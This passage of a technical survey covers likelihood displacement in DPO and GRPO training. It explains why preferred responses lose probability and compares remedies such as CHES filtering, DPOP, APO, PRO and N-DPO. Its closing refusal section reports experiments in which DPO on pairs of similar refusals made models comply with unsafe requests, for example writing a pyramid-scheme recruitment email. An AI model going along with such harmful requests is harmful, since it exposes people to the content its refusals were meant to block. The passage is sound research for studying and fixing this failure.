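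| | Yes | No | Never | No:Never ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | .15 | .80 | .05 | 16 |
| After | .58 | .42 | .01 | 43 |

The model now outranks "Never" by a wider margin, and its most likely answer is "Yes". This step changes only the hidden embedding. Training also changes the unembeddings, which adds the upward push on y⁺ from the free-score argument. Razin and colleagues put all the effects into one expression, to which the change in log π(y⁺) is proportional:

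m − (1 − π(y⁺) + π(y⁻)) × ⟨W₊, W₋⟩ − sum of π(z) × ⟨W_z, W₊ − W₋⟩ over all other tokens z

The term m is never negative and contains the contributions that raise the probability of y⁺. The middle term lowers that probability if the unembedding of y⁺ resembles that of y⁻, and the last term lowers it if the same change in the hidden embedding also favors other likely tokens. If training can't change the hidden embedding, only a positive multiple of 1 − π(y⁺) + π(y⁻) remains, so the probability of y⁺ rises. Razin and colleagues use this result to argue that the squeezing effect alone does not explain displacement.

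They also measured the unembeddings in their three models. For every pair of answers they tested, most of the difference W₊ − W₋ was at right angles to W₊. Since unembeddings tend to encode meaning as directions, this can explain why unrelated or opposite tokens gain probability.

### The CHES score

Longer responses pass through many contexts, each with its own hidden embedding. All contexts share the unembeddings, so a push in one context affects the others to the extent that their hidden embeddings are similar. Razin and colleagues summarize this in the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. Let s₊ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts the tokens of y⁺, and s₋ the same sum for y⁻. Then

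CHES = ⟨s₊, s₋⟩ − ‖s₊‖²

A higher CHES score predicts a larger fall in the probability of y⁺. The score has the same form as the gradient condition, with hidden embeddings in place of gradients. It simplifies the exact expression, which multiplies each pair of hidden embeddings by a coefficient that depends on the model's next-token predictions. CHES sets all of these coefficients to one. On average, at least about 69% of them were positive.

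To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked pairs from UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm by CHES. They then ran DPO separately on groups of 512 pairs taken from five points in the ranking, from lowest to highest. On UltraFeedback, ordering the groups by CHES gave the same order as ordering them by displacement for every model. Preferred responses lost the most log-probability in the highest group and gained in the lowest. Results on AlpacaFarm and with IPO were similar.

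Razin and colleagues ran the same test with two simpler measures of similarity, edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other) and the inner product of the last hidden embeddings. Neither predicted when preferred responses would lose probability. When the pairs were grouped by either measure, preferred responses gained probability in almost every group.

CHES partly measures length. Nearly all inner products between hidden embeddings are positive in current models (over 99% for Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback), so a longer response has a larger sum of embeddings. If s₊ is (2, 1) and s₋ is (4, 2), the score is 10 − 5 = 5. Swapping the two responses makes it 10 − 20 = −10, although they are as similar as before. Razin and colleagues noticed that high-scoring pairs often have a longer dispreferred response, but they didn't compare CHES with the difference in length,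 which would have been an informative baseline. A length-normalized version did pick out troublesome pairs in their refusal experiment, so CHES probably detects more than length.

CHES also predicts only how far the probability of y⁺ falls, not which responses gain probability. Razin and colleagues derived a formula for which responses gain, but found it hard to say in general what kind of response that is.

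### Other proposed causes

Displacement occurs in the single-token experiments, where an 8-billion-parameter model trains on one example, so neither limited capacity nor a large data set is necessary for it. Larger data sets can still make it worse. A second pair pushes the probability of y⁺ down if y⁺ is its dispreferred response, but it can also do so without this conflict. For example, training that raises the probability of "Sure" on one prompt tends to raise it on similar prompts, which can lower the probability of "Yes" on a prompt where "Yes" is the preferred answer.

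Several papers attribute the fall to similarity between the preferred and rejected responses, as *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) recounts, but they measure similarity in different ways. The failure of edit distance suggests that the choice of measure matters. The network can represent two texts very differently even when they share most of their words.

**Prior fine-tuning.** Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q∗*, argue that preferred responses should be expected to fall if the developer has already fine-tuned the model on them. Their argument starts from an identity:

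average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over responses sampled from π₀ = −KL(π₀ ‖ π)

The right side is negative unless the two models are identical, so any training that changes the model lowers the log-probability of the reference model's own responses on average. If fine-tuning has made the preferred responses typical of the reference model, their log-probability should fall too. In the experiments, the log-probabilities of both preferred and dispreferred responses fell when the model was fine-tuned before DPO. Without fine-tuning, the log-probability of preferred responses stayed above its reference level.

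This argument shows only that the average has to fall, as *From r to Q∗* acknowledges. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) therefore overstates it in describing it as showing that DPO inevitably lowers the probability of preferred responses. In the four-response example, going from the start to the distribution that rejects C and D lowers the average by 1.23, even though A and B both become more probable. Even after fine-tuning on the preferred responses, their probability need not fall, because DPO trains on those particular responses and could make them more probable while other typical outputs become less so. The identity also doesn't determine the size of the fall, which can be small because a small change to the model has a small KL divergence.

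Razin and colleagues reply that displacement also happens without prior fine-tuning. Their evidence is again the largest fall in probability between any two steps. But in all six settings without fine-tuning, the preferred token was still among the tokens whose probability had risen most after 100 steps in most or all runs. This agrees with the observation in *From r to Q∗*, so fine-tuning may well matter for the net change even if it isn't needed for a temporary fall.

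**Dominance of the dispreferred response.** Cho and colleagues attribute the fall to the dispreferred response's dominant influence on the DPO loss. The two log-probabilities have equal weight in the parameter update, but their gradients can differ greatly in size. Suppose the model's most likely next token has a probability of .97. If that token belongs to y⁺, the squared length of its log-probability's gradient with respect to the scores is below .002. If the corresponding token of y⁻ has a probability of .00001, the squared length is about 1.9, roughly a thousand times as large.

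This version of the dominance argument fits well with the others. Fine-tuning on preferred responses shortens their gradients, improbable tokens lengthen the gradient of y⁻, and similarity between the responses makes their gradients overlap. Dominance alone is not enough to lower the probability of y⁺, because if each response's score could change independently, the probability of y⁺ would rise however improbable y⁻ was.

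Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, propose that displacement happens because Z(x), the sum that normalizes the probabilities, cancels out of the DPO loss. In their example, three responses start at .4, .3 and .3, and DPO trains on one comparison between the first two. DPO lowers the likelihood of both and leaves the third unchanged, so the third's share of the total grows.

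The illustration assumes the fall it is meant to explain. A softmax keeps the probabilities summing to one at every step, as Im and colleagues themselves point out, so a real model's total can't shrink. If each response's score could change independently, training on that comparison would raise the preferred response's probability. The missing Z(x) allows both responses' probabilities to fall, but something else has to cause the fall.

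### Correct answers in reinforcement learning

Similar falls occur when the model trains on its own samples. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, samples several answers to a question and scores them. It then raises the probability of the tokens in answers that score above average and lowers the probability of those in the rest. Every token in an answer gets the same weight. If two of eight answers are correct, the weight is 1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one.

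Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, call it lazy likelihood displacement when correct answers lose probability or gain only a little. This definition is broader than that of displacement under DPO, since small gains also count. They sampled eight answers per mathematics question from models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and kept the questions that had both correct and wrong answers. For each question, they applied one GRPO update to the original model and measured how much the log-probability of the correct answers changed.

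With a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, correct answers lost probability on a substantial share of questions. With two Qwen models, many of the correct answers' gains in probability were close to zero. Removing the wrong answers from the update made the gains much larger, by several times on many questions, so lowering the probability of wrong answers was mostly responsible for the losses and small gains. On some questions, though, including the wrong answers increased the probability of the correct ones.

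The questions with the smallest gains had wrong answers that were almost right. One question asked how many odd primes there are below 30. The wrong answer listed the primes correctly but omitted 29 from its list of odd numbers, so it counted eight instead of nine. GRPO penalized the whole text, including correct steps that also appeared in correct answers. According to a token-level score derived from the same kind of theory as CHES, words such as "odd", "prime" and "intersection" accounted for much of the harm. A question-level version of the score identified 5 of the 10 most affected questions for the DeepSeek model, where random ranking would find fewer than 2.

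Ren adds that training on the tokens in one correct answer can also hold down the probability of other correct answers, but training can't simply leave out those tokens, because they help raise the probability of the answer they belong to.

The model had sampled all these answers itself. On-policy sampling may reduce the squeezing effect, but a wrong answer can still share correct steps with a right one.

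Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, found a more severe form of this fall in models that use a search engine to answer questions. In one run, the likelihood of correct responses stayed flat at first, then declined steadily from about step 60 to step 120 while the reward kept rising. After step 120 the likelihood dropped sharply, the gradients exploded and training collapsed. In tests of single updates with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the likelihood fell for more than half of the questions in this last phase.

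Their explanation again involves good steps inside failed attempts. A model usually begins with a search query, and by training step 140 about 60% of wrong responses began with a query that found the same documents as a correct response. GRPO penalized these queries because the final answer was wrong. The search results also contributed, because the model wouldn't have written that text itself and gave lower probabilities to whatever it wrote after it.

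The distribution of next tokens became flatter before the collapse, whereas Ren and Sutherland found peaked distributions under DPO. The probability of good responses can therefore fall whether the distribution flattens or sharpens. A penalty on falling likelihoods prevented the collapse, which suggests that the falls helped cause it.

### Why a model can improve anyway

A preferred response is only one of many good responses, and often not the best. Suppose DPO on A and C changes the probabilities of A, B, C and D in the four-response example from .40, .20, .30 and .10 to .30, .65, .04 and .01. A loses a quarter of its probability, but the probability of a good response, A or B, rises from 60% to 95%. DPO succeeds at general instruction following, where many responses are acceptable, and Razin and colleagues take this as a sign that displacement is often benign there.

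The fall may also come from very few tokens. Im and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on UltraFeedback and measured how much each token's log-probability changed. Most changes were between −2.5 and 2.5, but the largest drop in a response was typically around 10, which makes that token about 22,000 times less probable. If one token in a 200-token response drops by that much, the whole response becomes about 400 times less probable even if the log-probability of every other token rises by 0.02. A model could thus avoid one odd phrase and still write text much like the rest of the preferred response.

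Im and colleagues think this explains why DPO improves a model's writing despite displacement. Their explanation is plausible, but they don't show that the outlier tokens are unimportant, and one word such as "not" can reverse an answer's meaning. When they added a penalty that mainly affected these tokens, the model's AlpacaEval 2 score rose by more than 20% in relative terms and its scores on general benchmarks by more than 9%. Displacement may therefore have done harm even where DPO seemed to work, though the new loss also divided log-probabilities by length, so the penalty may not account for all of the improvement.

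GRPO gives a cleaner comparison. Deng, Ren and colleagues found that full GRPO training raised Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 19.1% to 41.1%. The version that ignored wrong answers reached only 39.8%. In this experiment, pushing down wrong answers improved the score overall, even though it also took probability away from correct ones.

Displacement is less likely to be benign when few responses are acceptable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* lists four papers in which DPO tended to reduce performance on mathematics and reasoning. A mathematics problem may have many valid derivations, but most text that resembles a correct solution is wrong, so any probability the recorded solution loses is likely to go to an error. Displacement can also be harmful when many responses are acceptable. When Razin and colleagues trained models to refuse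 unsafe requests, probability shifted to harmful answers, even though many different refusals would have been acceptable.

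## Training changes that protect the preferred response

Many variants of DPO aim to lower the probability of y⁻ without lowering that of y⁺. This goal is stricter than outranking, but meeting it doesn't always amount to rejecting. A loss that protects y⁺ may also limit how far the probability of y⁻ falls, or take probability from good responses outside the pair.

### Two weights and a band

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, describe most of these losses in the same terms. If a loss depends only on log π(y⁺) and log π(y⁻), a training step on one pair always has the form

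update = d⁺ × g⁺ − d⁻ × g⁻

Here g⁺ and g⁻ are the gradients of the two log-probabilities, which depend on the network and the data. The choice of loss affects only the weights d⁺ and d⁻. Under DPO both weights are β × σ(−βm), so they are always equal. For small steps, the two log-probabilities change at these rates:

rate for y⁺ = d⁺ × ‖g⁺‖² − d⁻ × ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩

rate for y⁻ = d⁺ × ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ − d⁻ × ‖g⁻‖²

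Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between the gradients. It is usually positive, which means that pushing y⁻ down also drags y⁺ down. In that case y⁺ holds steady or rises while y⁻ holds steady or falls if

ρ ≤ (d⁺ × ‖g⁺‖) / (d⁻ × ‖g⁻‖) ≤ 1/ρ

Chen, Wu and colleagues call this condition the disentanglement band. Below the band y⁺ falls, and above it y⁻ rises.

Suppose g⁻ is four times as long as g⁺ and ρ is 0.5, so the band runs from 0.5 to 2. The table gives the rates for several pairs of weights, with the length of g⁺ set to 1.

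| d⁺ | d⁻ | Band ratio | Rate for y⁺ | Rate for y⁻ | Rate for the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | −1 | −14 | 13 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.26 | −0.9 | −13.2 | 12.3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −12 | 12 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −6 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | −2 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0 | n/a | 1 | 2 | −1 |

The first row is DPO, which lowers the probability of y⁺ in this example. Doubling the weight on y⁺ and halving the weight on y⁻ both prevent this and move the model in the same direction, but halving the weight on y⁻ takes a step half as long. The last row is likelihood training on y⁺ alone, which here raises y⁻ faster than y⁺.

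Chen, Wu and colleagues also propose reward calibration, which rescales the two weights during training so that their ratio is more likely to fall in the band. It can be added to an existing loss, and benchmark scores improved in several settings.

The band does not constrain responses outside the pair. In the four-response example, A could rise from .40 to .41 and C could fall from .30 to .05, as intended, while D, the harmful answer, rises from .10 to .34.

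### Likelihood terms on the preferred response

The simplest remedy adds supervised fine-tuning on y⁺ to the DPO loss:

loss = DPO loss − λ × log π(y⁺ | x) / |y⁺|

The new term adds a constant to d⁺. As the margin grows, DPO's own weights shrink toward zero but the constant remains, so the ratio eventually passes the top of the band. From then on, training is almost pure likelihood training, and its goal has shifted from outranking to rejecting every response except the preferred one.

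DPO-Positive (DPOP) adds a penalty that pushes up the probability of y⁺ only while it is below its value under the reference model. It does this by subtracting λ × max(0, log(π₀(y⁺ | x) / π(y⁺ | x))) from the margin.

ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) drops the reference model and combines likelihood training with a comparison of odds, p / (1 − p), where p is a response's average probability per token. The odds ratio depends on how high the two probabilities are, as well as on their ratio. If y⁺ has an average of .8 and y⁻ has .6, the odds ratio is 2.7, but halving both averages reduces it to 1.6. ORPO's ranking term therefore penalizes a shared fall that would leave DPO's loss unchanged.

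Im and colleagues trained three models on UltraFeedback to compare two of these remedies with DPO and their own method, N-DPO. Each table cell gives the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, followed by the average change on seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks.

| Training | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | OLMo 7B SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 / n/a | 18.8 / n/a | 4.5 / n/a |
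| DPO | 23.7 / −2.8 | 21.7 / −3.3 | 9.0 / −1.6 |
| DPO plus likelihood | 20.1 / +3.9 | 4.1 / +0.5 | 2.7 / −4.9 |
| DPOP | 18.2 / +0.8 | 15.9 / +1.4 | 4.4 / +1.3 |
| N-DPO | 25.5 / −1.0 | 25.0 / +3.0 | 9.9 / +0.7 |

Adding likelihood training to DPO lowered the win rate of all three models, and left Llama and OLMo worse than before any preference training. Llama also ranked only 38% of held-out UltraFeedback pairs correctly by average log-probability relative to the reference model, compared with 75% after DPO alone. DPOP avoided DPO's losses on the benchmarks, but barely changed the win rate of two of the three models.

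A likely reason is the quality of the preferred responses. About 80% of those in UltraFeedback come from models weaker than Llama 3 8B Instruct, according to *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. A likelihood term teaches a stronger model to imitate these responses. The term makes more sense if y⁺ is something the developer wants the model to write, such as a correct proof.

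ORPO had similar trouble in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Llama 3 8B trained with ORPO scored 5.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and 14.4% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, while the same model trained with DPO scored 9.4% and 20.4%. Two other losses with likelihood terms, SLiC-HF and contrastive preference optimization (CPO), also scored lower than DPO on every benchmark, with both Llama and Mistral.

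### A weaker push on the dispreferred response

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, shrink the part of the loss that concerns y⁻. Let r⁺ and r⁻ be the rewards that DPO implies, β log(π / π₀) for each response. Then

DPO-Shift loss = −log σ(r⁺ − f × r⁻), with f between 0 and 1

Compared with a DPO step, a step with a weaker push on y⁻ changes the log-probability of y⁺ by an extra amount proportional to (1 − f) × ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩, and the margin by an extra amount proportional to (1 − f) × (⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ − ‖g⁻‖²). Usually, the first change makes y⁺ more likely and the second reduces the margin. On test pairs from UltraFeedback, with a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Yang and colleagues found that the first was positive for 71% of pairs and the second negative for 82%. For most of the remaining 29%, the weaker push leaves y⁺ less likely than DPO would.

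Yang and colleagues recommend an f close to 1, which gives up little of the margin. They report better scores than DPO's on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, and consistently higher win rates. But an f this high protects the preferred response only weakly. At f = 0.95, the D-dominant distribution from the four-response example still has a lower loss than the starting distribution (.681 against .693). At f = 0.5, its loss is higher (.760). But with a smaller f, the loss also falls if the probabilities of y⁺ and y⁻ rise by the same factor. That added probability would come from responses outside the pair, so the change moves away from rejecting the loser.

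*ACPO*, which stands for asymmetric constrained preference optimization, adjusts the multiplier as training proceeds. It sets a target for the margin of 0.1 per token of the two responses combined, and computes

multiplier = (r⁺ − target) / r⁻, limited to the range from 0 to 1

If both responses have 100 tokens, the target is 20. With r⁺ = 2 and r⁻ = −25, the multiplier is .72, and with r⁺ = 10 and r⁻ = −20 it is .5. The push on y⁻ thus fades as the pair exceeds its target. (In the experiments the range was .3 to .95, so the push never stopped entirely.)

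With InternVL3 14B, a model that takes images as input, ACPO kept r⁺ near +10 and r⁻ near −20. DPO ended at about +2 and −25, so ACPO protected y⁺ without reducing the margin. The table gives scores on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if particular objects appear in an image.

| Training | InternVL3 14B | InternVL3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5 | 88.8 |
| DPO | 86.9 | 86.9 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.95 | 89.0 | 86.9 |
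| ACPO | 89.2 | 89.3 |

The fixed multiplier achieved nearly all of ACPO's improvement over DPO with the larger model but none with the smaller one. When the multiplier was fixed at 1 in the 14B model, the POPE score dropped back to 86.9, but the MMBench score stayed at .83. Protecting y⁺ therefore seems to have reduced hallucinated objects without improving general visual understanding. The result is hard to check because the training data are proprietary.

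Both methods assume that y⁺ should be protected, but *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* argues that raising the probability of y⁺ makes the model worse if the model already writes better answers. The paper therefore proposes one loss for that case and another for when y⁺ is better than the model's answers.

APO-zero loss = −σ(r⁺) + σ(r⁻)

APO-down loss = σ(r⁺) − σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

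APO-zero pushes the probability of y⁺ up and that of y⁻ down, and each push weakens as that response's probability moves away from its reference value. The two pushes are equally strong at first, so training starts in the same direction as DPO and may lower the probability of y⁺ for a while. At β = 0.1, the push on y⁻ has halved once its log-probability has fallen by about 18. In the earlier example, y⁺ would stop falling at roughly that point. APO-down at first pushes only y⁻ down, then pushes y⁺ down too, but less strongly.

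The experiments used Llama 3 8B Instruct and four sets of pairs for the same 32,000 prompts. Each figure in the table is the largest gain, in percentage points, among 18 checkpoints on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers.

| Preferred response | Dispreferred response | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model's answer, mostly a weaker model | Another model's answer | 1.1 | 0.8 | 2.7 |
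| Llama's own answer | Llama's own answer | 4.0 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's light revision of Llama's answer | Llama's own answer | 0.6 | 7.7 | −1.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's own answer | Llama's own answer | −5.0 | −1.7 | −6.5 |

In the first row, the loss designed to lower the probability of y⁺ did best, which is direct evidence against always protecting y⁺. APO-zero did best when y⁺ was better than what the model would have written, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. On a later version of the benchmark with different questions, its lead over DPO on the revised answers shrank from 7.1 points to 0.9.

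The last two rows show that the probabilities of a pair reveal little about quality. In both, y⁺ comes from a stronger model, and the probabilities of y⁺ and y⁻ followed similar paths during training. But the light revisions improved the model and the independent answers damaged it, presumably because independent answers differ from Llama's in many ways unrelated to quality. On the independent answers, plain likelihood training did better than all three losses, with a gain of 2.5 points.

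### Fixing an absolute level

Other remedies address underdetermination itself by giving the loss an absolute level. Proximalized preference optimization (PRO), proposed by Guo and colleagues, extends the coin term from the recorded pairs to every response without listing them all. It treats all responses outside the data as a single "hyper response" H, whose probability is one minus the total probability of the responses in the data.

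For preference pairs, PRO amounts to DPO with invented ties. It pretends that raters also compared y⁺ with H and y⁻ with H and had no preference. With one pair per prompt, and up to a constant factor, the loss is

PRO loss = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) + κ × [t(r⁺ − r_H) + t(r⁻ − r_H)], where t(z) = −log σ(z) − log σ(−z)

The function t has its minimum at zero, and κ sets the strength of the ties. Long responses have such small probabilities that H starts with almost all of the total probability, and r_H stays close to zero. The ties then pull r⁺ and r⁻ separately toward zero, which gives each response an absolute level.

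At κ = 1 and β = 0.1, the loss is lowest when y⁺ is about 200 times more probable relative to H than at the start, and y⁻ about 200 times less. A long y⁺ remains very improbable even after this gain, so other responses lose almost no probability. This is a mild form of rejecting the loser. In the four-response example, where A starts at .40, the same optimum gives A .996 and B and D .004 together, which is rejecting all but the preferred. With β = 1, the optimum would give A .59, C .15, and B and D .26 together. PRO doesn't determine how B and D divide their share, but it rules out the D-dominant distribution.

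Guo and colleagues found that PRO raised the probability of preferred responses. They also trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback with several values of β and reported each method's best results. The pairwise version of PRO had a length-corrected win rate of 20.2% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 18.4% for DPO. Without the correction, it was slightly behind, at 19.6% to DPO's 19.8%. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, it scored 29.0 to DPO's 19.2. Raising the probability of preferred responses therefore did little or no harm to performance in these tests.

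An experiment by Guo and colleagues shows why a level matters most when training relies on bad examples. They discarded 99% of the desirable responses in HH-RLHF and trained Pythia 6.9B on the rest, using a version of PRO for single responses. At first the model produced repeated, meaningless tokens and won only 6% of comparisons with the data set's preferred responses. Increasing β didn't help. Strengthening the coin term sevenfold raised the win rate to 57%, higher than the 53% achieved by training on the full data set.

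N-DPO, the method in the last row of the table from Im and colleagues, instead preserves the total probability of the pair. It divides DPO's log-probabilities by length and adds the penalty

λ × [log((p⁺ + p⁻) / (p₀⁺ + p₀⁻))]²

where p is a response's average probability per token (a geometric mean) and p₀ is the same average under the reference model. If the penalty applied to whole responses in the four-response example, A and C would have to keep their combined .70. A could then take everything C lost, while B and D kept their probabilities. That would be rejecting the loser and nothing more, although D would also remain as likely as before.

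The constraint is looser when it uses average probabilities per token. If p⁺ is .8 and p⁻ is .7, then p⁻ can fall to .5 while p⁺ rises to 1. For a response of 100 tokens, that drop would make y⁻ about 400 trillion times less probable, so training can still strongly reject y⁻ despite the penalty.

N-DPO kept preferred responses at a similar likelihood throughout training and had a higher win rate than DPO with all three models. Adding the penalty to SimPO gave mixed results. With Llama, preferred responses kept a similar likelihood and dispreferred ones fell much further, but the AlpacaEval 2 win rate dropped from 26.7% to 25.5%. Llama's average benchmark score rose by 2.6 points. With OLMo, the win rate rose from 5.2% to 8.7%, while the benchmark average dropped by 4.1 points.

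*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* replaces the KL penalty in DPO's derivation with an f-divergence, which is the sum of π₀(y) × f(t) over all responses, where t = π(y) / π₀(y). KL is the case f(t) = t log t. Each choice of f gives its own version of the DPO loss, in which the slope of f replaces the logarithm.

The paper's argument concerns where f has its minimum. For KL this is at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. A penalty computed only on the responses in the data would therefore reward the model for cutting each of them to 37% of its reference probability, and that incomplete penalty leads to exactly the same DPO loss as the full one. Avoiding this incentive requires an f whose minimum is at 1 or above. The paper proves that the condition is necessary, but not that it is enough to prevent displacement. Its own choice is f(t) = ½ (log t)², which gives

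SquaredPO loss = −log σ( β × [log(t⁺) / t⁺ − log(t⁻) / t⁻] )

The expression log(t) / t peaks at t = e, so making y⁺ more than 2.7 times as probable as under the reference model does not lower the loss. The expression also falls very quickly as t approaches zero. At β = 0.01, the value in the experiments, y⁻ needs to become only about 150 times less probable for the loss to drop below .001. Under DPO, the same change would lower the loss only from .693 to .668. SquaredPO thus protects y⁺ partly by requiring very little rejection of y⁻.

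The results fit that description. The paper trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with the original model's.

| Epochs | SquaredPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 34.7% |

Preferred responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO. Of those whose probability fell in the first epoch, 99.6% kept falling in each of the next three epochs under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. However, the win rate never rose much above 50%. Reducing displacement kept prolonged training from ruining the model but did not make it noticeably better than it was at the start. DPO stopped after one epoch did about as well, and scored slightly higher on AlpacaEval 2 (29.6% against 29.2%). The paper used standard DPO settings without tuning them for SquaredPO, so better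 results may be possible.

### Treating some pairs differently

A developer can also keep the DPO loss but not apply it to pairs that would make the preferred response less likely. Some researchers identify such pairs, for instance by CHES score, and discard them, but the preferred responses in them may still be worth learning from.

Pang and colleagues' MixDPO first applies DPO to pairs with a clear winner, judged by the gap between the two responses' ratings in the data set. It then uses plain likelihood training on the preferred responses from the remaining pairs. This is sensible because likelihood training doesn't specifically lower the probability of the rejected response, which may be almost as good.

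With Llama 3 8B and a cutoff of 0.5, which sent 7,387 UltraFeedback pairs to likelihood training, MixDPO had a length-corrected score of 14.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with DPO's 9.4%. On Arena-Hard, it scored 16.6%, below DPO's 20.4%. Raising the cutoff to 1 reduced the AlpacaEval score to 6.5%, and raising it to 1.5, which sent about half of the pairs to likelihood training, reduced the score to 3.8%. The model had scored 3.7% before preference training, so overusing the likelihood term removed nearly all of the benefit of the preferences. The easy-to-hard order of the training data also contributed to MixDPO's gain, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of protecting y⁺ alone.

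*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* uses difficult pairs only to test small changes to the model. Its method, ComPO, first runs DPO on the pairs whose two responses differ by more than 3 in log-probability under the reference model. For the remaining, difficult pairs, it tries 1,600 to 1,800 random changes to the network's output layer. A change passes if it raises the average log-probability of the preferred responses in a small batch and lowers that of the dispreferred ones; otherwise it fails. ComPO then combines the changes into one step, toward those that passed and away from those that failed. If too few pass, it skips the step.

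The pass condition tests directly, rather than through gradients, for the pattern that the disentanglement band describes. The paper proves that the basic version converges, but the proof assumes that some hidden function ranks all possible models exactly as the test does. This can't hold in general. Suppose that one model raises the log-probability of y⁺ by 2 and that of y⁻ by 1 relative to the current model, and another raises them by 1 and 1.5. Neither passes against the current model, and the current model doesn't pass against either of them, so the function must rank all three equally. But the first model passes against the second, so the function must also rank the first higher.

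In the paper's example pairs, the method raises the probability of y⁺ and lowers that of y⁻, though only slightly. In one run with Llama 3 8B Instruct, y⁺ became about 3% more probable and y⁻ about 10% less. The table shows results for the two instruction-tuned models. Each cell gives the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate, the Arena-Hard win rate and the MT-Bench score out of 10.

| Training | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
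|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 24.1 / 14.4 / 5.9 | 32.6 / 22.9 / 7.9 |
| DPO without the difficult pairs | 23.9 / 14.2 / 5.7 | 32.9 / 22.9 / 7.9 |
| The same, followed by ComPO | 26.2 / 10.5 / 7.7 | 35.8 / 23.1 / 8.1 |

Leaving out the difficult pairs made almost no difference, which suggests either that they did little harm or that a small gap in log-probability is a poor way to find the harmful ones. ComPO improved every score for Llama. For Mistral, it improved two of the three scores, but the win rate on Arena-Hard fell by more than a quarter.

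## Refusals

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests requires rejecting harmful answers, not just outranking them, because each request has countless harmful answers and their combined probability should be near zero. If it is .10, the model refuses nine times in ten, but someone who asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

A preference pair requires much less. Suppose that A and B in the four-response example are refusals and C and D are harmful answers, so the model starts out refusing 60% of the time. Ranking A above C permits the D-dominant distribution, in which the model refuses only 3% of the time. Ranking A above B doesn't involve a harmful answer. If training on that pair moved the probabilities of A, B, C and D from .40, .20, .30 and .10 to .28, .02, .50 and .20, A would become 14 times as probable as B instead of twice. The DPO loss at β =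 0.1 would fall from .693 to .601, while the refusal rate would drop from 60% to 30%.

*MCP Safety Training* (2025) used DPO on 4,410 pairs to train tool-using models to refuse malicious requests that look harmless. The trained models often refused a request on some attempts but not others. The best model, Llama 3.1 8B, refused only a third of the test requests on every attempt. Across the models, the average refusal rate was about 3.8 times the rate of refusing on every attempt.

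### The SORRY-Bench experiment

Razin and colleagues used DPO to make two chat models, Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct, refuse more often. Both already refused most unsafe requests. The training prompts were about 370 of the 450 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench. For each prompt, the model being trained wrote two responses, and a judge model labelled each one as a refusal or not. A refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal. If both responses had the same label, a reward model chose between them (choosing at random gave similar results).

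One pass through the data, only about a dozen updates, made both models refuse less often, the opposite of what was intended. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. The pairs were meant only to encourage refusing, whereas safety training often trades refusals for helpfulness.

The cause was that the models already refused so often that both responses in a pair were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. When Llama was asked for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, for example, it wrote two short refusals that differed mainly in wording. After DPO trained it to prefer one of them, it wrote the email. The log-probability of the preferred responses fell by an average of 48 with Llama and 59 with Gemma, and much of that probability went to answers that complied.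 The same pattern appeared in the single-token experiment, where training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" raised the probability of "Yes".

Razin and colleagues also trained separately on pairs of two refusals and pairs of two non-refusals. Refusal rates dropped in both cases. The drop is less surprising for non-refusals, since the preferred response in those pairs is a harmful answer.

The researchers chose the largest of five learning rates at which the loss still fell. The experiment therefore shows that DPO can undo a model's refusals, but not how often it does so in ordinary use, and they don't claim that it always does.

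### Filtering the pairs or adding a likelihood term

As one remedy, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores, the pairs whose two responses the model represents least similarly. They also tried adding a likelihood term for the preferred response, and replacing the pairs with human-labelled ones from SORRY-Bench, in which a refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal. The table shows the average change in the log-probability of preferred responses.

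| Training | Gemma 2B IT | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO plus likelihood | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
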